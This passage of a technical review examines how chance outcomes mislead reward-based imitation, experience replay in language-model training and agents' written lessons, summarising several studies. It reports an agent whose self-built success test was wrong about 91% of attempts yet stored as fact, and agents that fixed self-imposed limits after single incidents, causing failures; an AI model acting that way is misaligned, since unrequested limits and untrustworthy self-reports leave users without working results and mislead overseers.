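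The method assumes that a program earns the same reward every time it runs. Suppose instead that program A succeeds 50% of the time and program B 60%. After one success each, the memory records a reward of 1 for both, which gives no basis for preferring B. The method also discards any fresh sample that matches a stored program, because in a deterministic environment a repeat adds no information. With random outcomes, those repeats could show that B is better.

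### Why a record of successes misleads

Collecting more successes doesn't solve the problem. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied methods that use recorded episodes to learn which actions tend to precede a given total reward. The user then asks for a high reward, and the agent imitates the episodes that achieved it. Decision Transformer is the best-known of these methods.

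Their simplest test has three actions, each taken in a third of the recorded episodes. A safe action always pays 1. One of two gambles also pays 1 half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. Among the episodes that paid exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. An agent that imitates them earns on average:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

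A larger dataset would only make the estimate of the one-third share more precise. The agent needs data on the losing gambles, but selecting episodes by reward removed them.

Training a language model to imitate its own successful rollouts has the same effect. If the model uses strategy $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and it succeeds with probability $p_a$, the strategy's share of the successes is:

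$$P(a \mid \text{success}) = \frac{\pi(a)\,p_a}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,p_b}$$

Suppose the model uses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. A then supplies 88% of the successes, even though it is the worse strategy. If the developer collects new rollouts after each round of imitation, the odds of the model using B grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and it uses B about as often as A after 12 rounds. If the developer keeps replaying the first set of successes, the model continues to use A 88% of the time.

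Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of imitation reliably reaches a target only if selecting episodes by that target doesn't change how likely the environment's random outcomes are. Their remedy, ESPER, groups episodes by what the agent did and replaces each episode's reward with its group's average. One network assigns the groups, and a second is trained to predict what the environment will do next from the group label. Training adjusts the groups to make that prediction harder while keeping them informative about the agent's actions.

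In the gambling test, losing and winning gambles end up in the same group, so an agent asked for a reward of 1 always takes the safe action. On a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games, compared with 57% for imitation based on each episode's own reward. Training the imitation method on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them made no difference.

ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings. A group average also needs enough episodes, because a strategy with only one recorded attempt that succeeded by chance still has an average of 1.

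### Replay in language-model training

Language models change quickly during training, so much recent work on replay deals with rollouts that are out of date. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, replay rollouts with large rewards or penalties more often, but reduce each rollout's priority as it ages:

$$\text{priority} = |r|\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

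Here $r$ is the reward, $\Delta$ is the number of updates since the rollout and $\tau$ controls how fast the priority fades. Replay with this priority improved results by 46% on a search task, and by much more on the Sokoban puzzle, compared with training on fresh rollouts alone. Prioritized replay without the age discount tended to make results worse.

Replay methods often multiply an old rollout's update by the rollout's current probability divided by its probability when the model produced it. If the model is now half as likely to produce the rollout, the update is half as large. This corrects for changes in the policy, but the reward stays at 1 even if the rollout succeeded by luck.

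*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to rollouts with large advantages, whether positive or negative. In a group with one success and seven failures, the success's advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as each failure's. With the paper's settings, replay picks the success about 2.6 times as often as any one failure. This is useful if the success shows a rare good strategy, but it also favours a lucky success, or an unlucky failure among seven successes.

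Two limits keep the repetition small. Each update includes all the fresh rollouts that carry a training signal plus half as many old ones, and the system deletes rollouts more than ten updates old. It therefore reuses a stored rollout about 0.5 times on average before deleting it, and reuses a lone success in a group of eight perhaps once. The method raised the average score on five maths tests by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The largest gain was for a 4-billion-parameter model whose results varied by more than 1.7 points between runs.

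In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed that replay can spread bad reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model and had a larger model check the reasoning behind its correct answers. On problems of medium difficulty, the reasoning was sound in 64.7% of the answers without code and 54.5% of those with it. According to the researchers, keeping such flawed answers in the replay memory led the model to habitually add invalid code. They call the growth of these errors a "snowball effect".

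Their method replays the successful attempt that the current model is least uncertain about, because sound reasoning tended to have lower uncertainty. It also delays replay until the model solves more than 35% of a batch on the first try, and drops problems that the model solves every time. Average maths accuracy rose from 45.3% to 48.3%, but results were worse than with ordinary training when replay made up three-quarters of the training batch. Low uncertainty is also an imperfect test of sound reasoning, since a model can be confident when it uses a bad shortcut.

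A weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model benefited from replaying its early "lucky hits". Ordinary training collapsed because the model earned so few rewards, but replay kept training stable. Each problem has a fixed answer, so an answer that was right once will be right again, even if the reasoning behind it was poor.

Random outcomes would make this kind of replay riskier. ExGRPO puts each stored success in a group with seven new rollouts. Suppose the stored success used strategy A, and all seven new rollouts fail, four using A and three using B. The group average is 1/8, so the stored success has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125. Before any further weighting, the advantages add up to +0.375 for A and −0.375 for B. Without the stored success, this group would not have changed the model. Each replay of the old success can favour A again, even though A keeps failing.

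Zhan et al. and Yoo et al. tested replay mainly on problems with fixed answers. Ma et al. also trained agents that act over several turns, but they studied the effects of old data rather than luck. None of these studies measured whether replay makes a strategy that succeeded by chance last longer.

### Lessons written after one result

An agent can also carry a past result forward by writing a lesson after one task and reading it before the next. The lesson can change what the agent tries, even though its parameters stay the same. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a chance outcome can affect later decisions this way.

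The experiment used 256 invented office tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of their past results. In one task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to only 83.8%, so it should hardly affect the choice.

For each task, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run with one of the tools and assigned it a success or a brief failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. For comparison, other sessions saw an irrelevant note in place of the lesson. Averaged over 11 models, these are the shares of sessions that chose the worse tool:

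| Previous run | With the lesson | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The study's main measure, the interaction, is how much more the choice depends on the previous outcome with the lesson than with the irrelevant note. For the better tool, it is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points. For the worse tool, it is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.5.

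The second session already had a report of the failure, so the lesson added no new observation. The lesson's effect also depended on that report. When the same lesson followed a reported success of the better tool, only 0.2% of sessions chose the worse one. Sessions may have given the failure extra weight because it appeared twice, or they may have followed the lesson's advice. The study can't separate these explanations, because no session received a note that only repeated the failure.

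Some switches weren't clear mistakes, because half of the tasks had no note in the log about whether failures were independent, and a recent failure could suggest that the tool was still broken. The interaction was +0.181 in those tasks and +0.042 in the other half, where the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events.

The result fits the hot stove effect, because in some sessions an unlucky failure led the agent away from the better option. The result is weaker evidence that lucky successes are harmless. The log included at least 180 runs of each tool, so the agent could easily see that the worse tool's success was unusual. An agent without such a log might react differently.

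### Which models switched, and what helped

The interaction varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, whether they saw the lesson or the irrelevant note. The interaction was small for GPT-6 Luna (+0.031) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (+0.047). Among the other six models, it ranged from +0.105 for Grok 4.7 to +0.352 for Qwen 3.8 Max.

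Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a note that asked the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if the decision was unsound. The other used the same instructions after successes and failures, and let the model say that nothing needed to change. For the six models with the largest effects, these are the shares that chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one:

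| Model | Original instructions | With the added note | Same instructions for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Across all 11 models, the added note lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%, and the shared instructions lowered it to 3.1%. The shared instructions reliably helped five of the six models in the table, and the note helped three. Neither reliably helped Mistral Large 4.

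The original failure instructions may cause part of the problem, because they tell the model to explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent another failure, which assumes something was wrong with the decision. In three example lessons, the model recommended switching tools after an error during a run, and in the next session it applied this advice to its first choice in a new run. Nakayashiki didn't measure how often this happened.

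The study covers a single lesson, read once before the agent chose between two tools, and the agent never ran either tool. Each model read only its own lessons, so a difference between models could come from how they wrote the lessons or how they read them. The failures were also never signs of a lasting fault, and an instruction that makes an agent ignore a chance failure might make it slow to notice a tool that has broken.

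### Wrong beliefs that pass to later tasks

In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write control programs for robots and save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. The library usually helped, by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points in one comparison across models and tasks. But the agents had no routine for rechecking saved lessons, so mistakes could persist.

In one set of runs, Claude Opus 5 practised without an outside judge and had to build its own test of success. In its first session, one run based this test on 16 episodes, only three of which were failures. In all three, the object happened not to move. The test later marked 699 attempts as successful and was wrong about 91% of them. It also determined when the robot stopped, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object.

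The agent stored the test's mistaken verdict as fact, and all its later sessions started with it. Overall, this run succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without this test. Runs with identical setups often differ widely, so the mistake may not explain the whole gap, but it clearly stopped the robot from making attempts that could have succeeded.

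A library's effect also depends on which model wrote it. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own, and 60.6% with one written by Opus. In the failures the researchers inspected, GPT-5.6-sol had reused numerical settings from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they failed in a new scene.

On physical robots, an agent could turn a single bad experience into a permanent rule. In 87 of the 116 failed or partly successful tests that the researchers examined, the robot's program stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, usually after one incident during practice. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 limited the robot's reach to 0.49 metres with the gripper held vertically. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres, but the agent kept its limit, and the robot failed both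 test scenes that required a longer reach.
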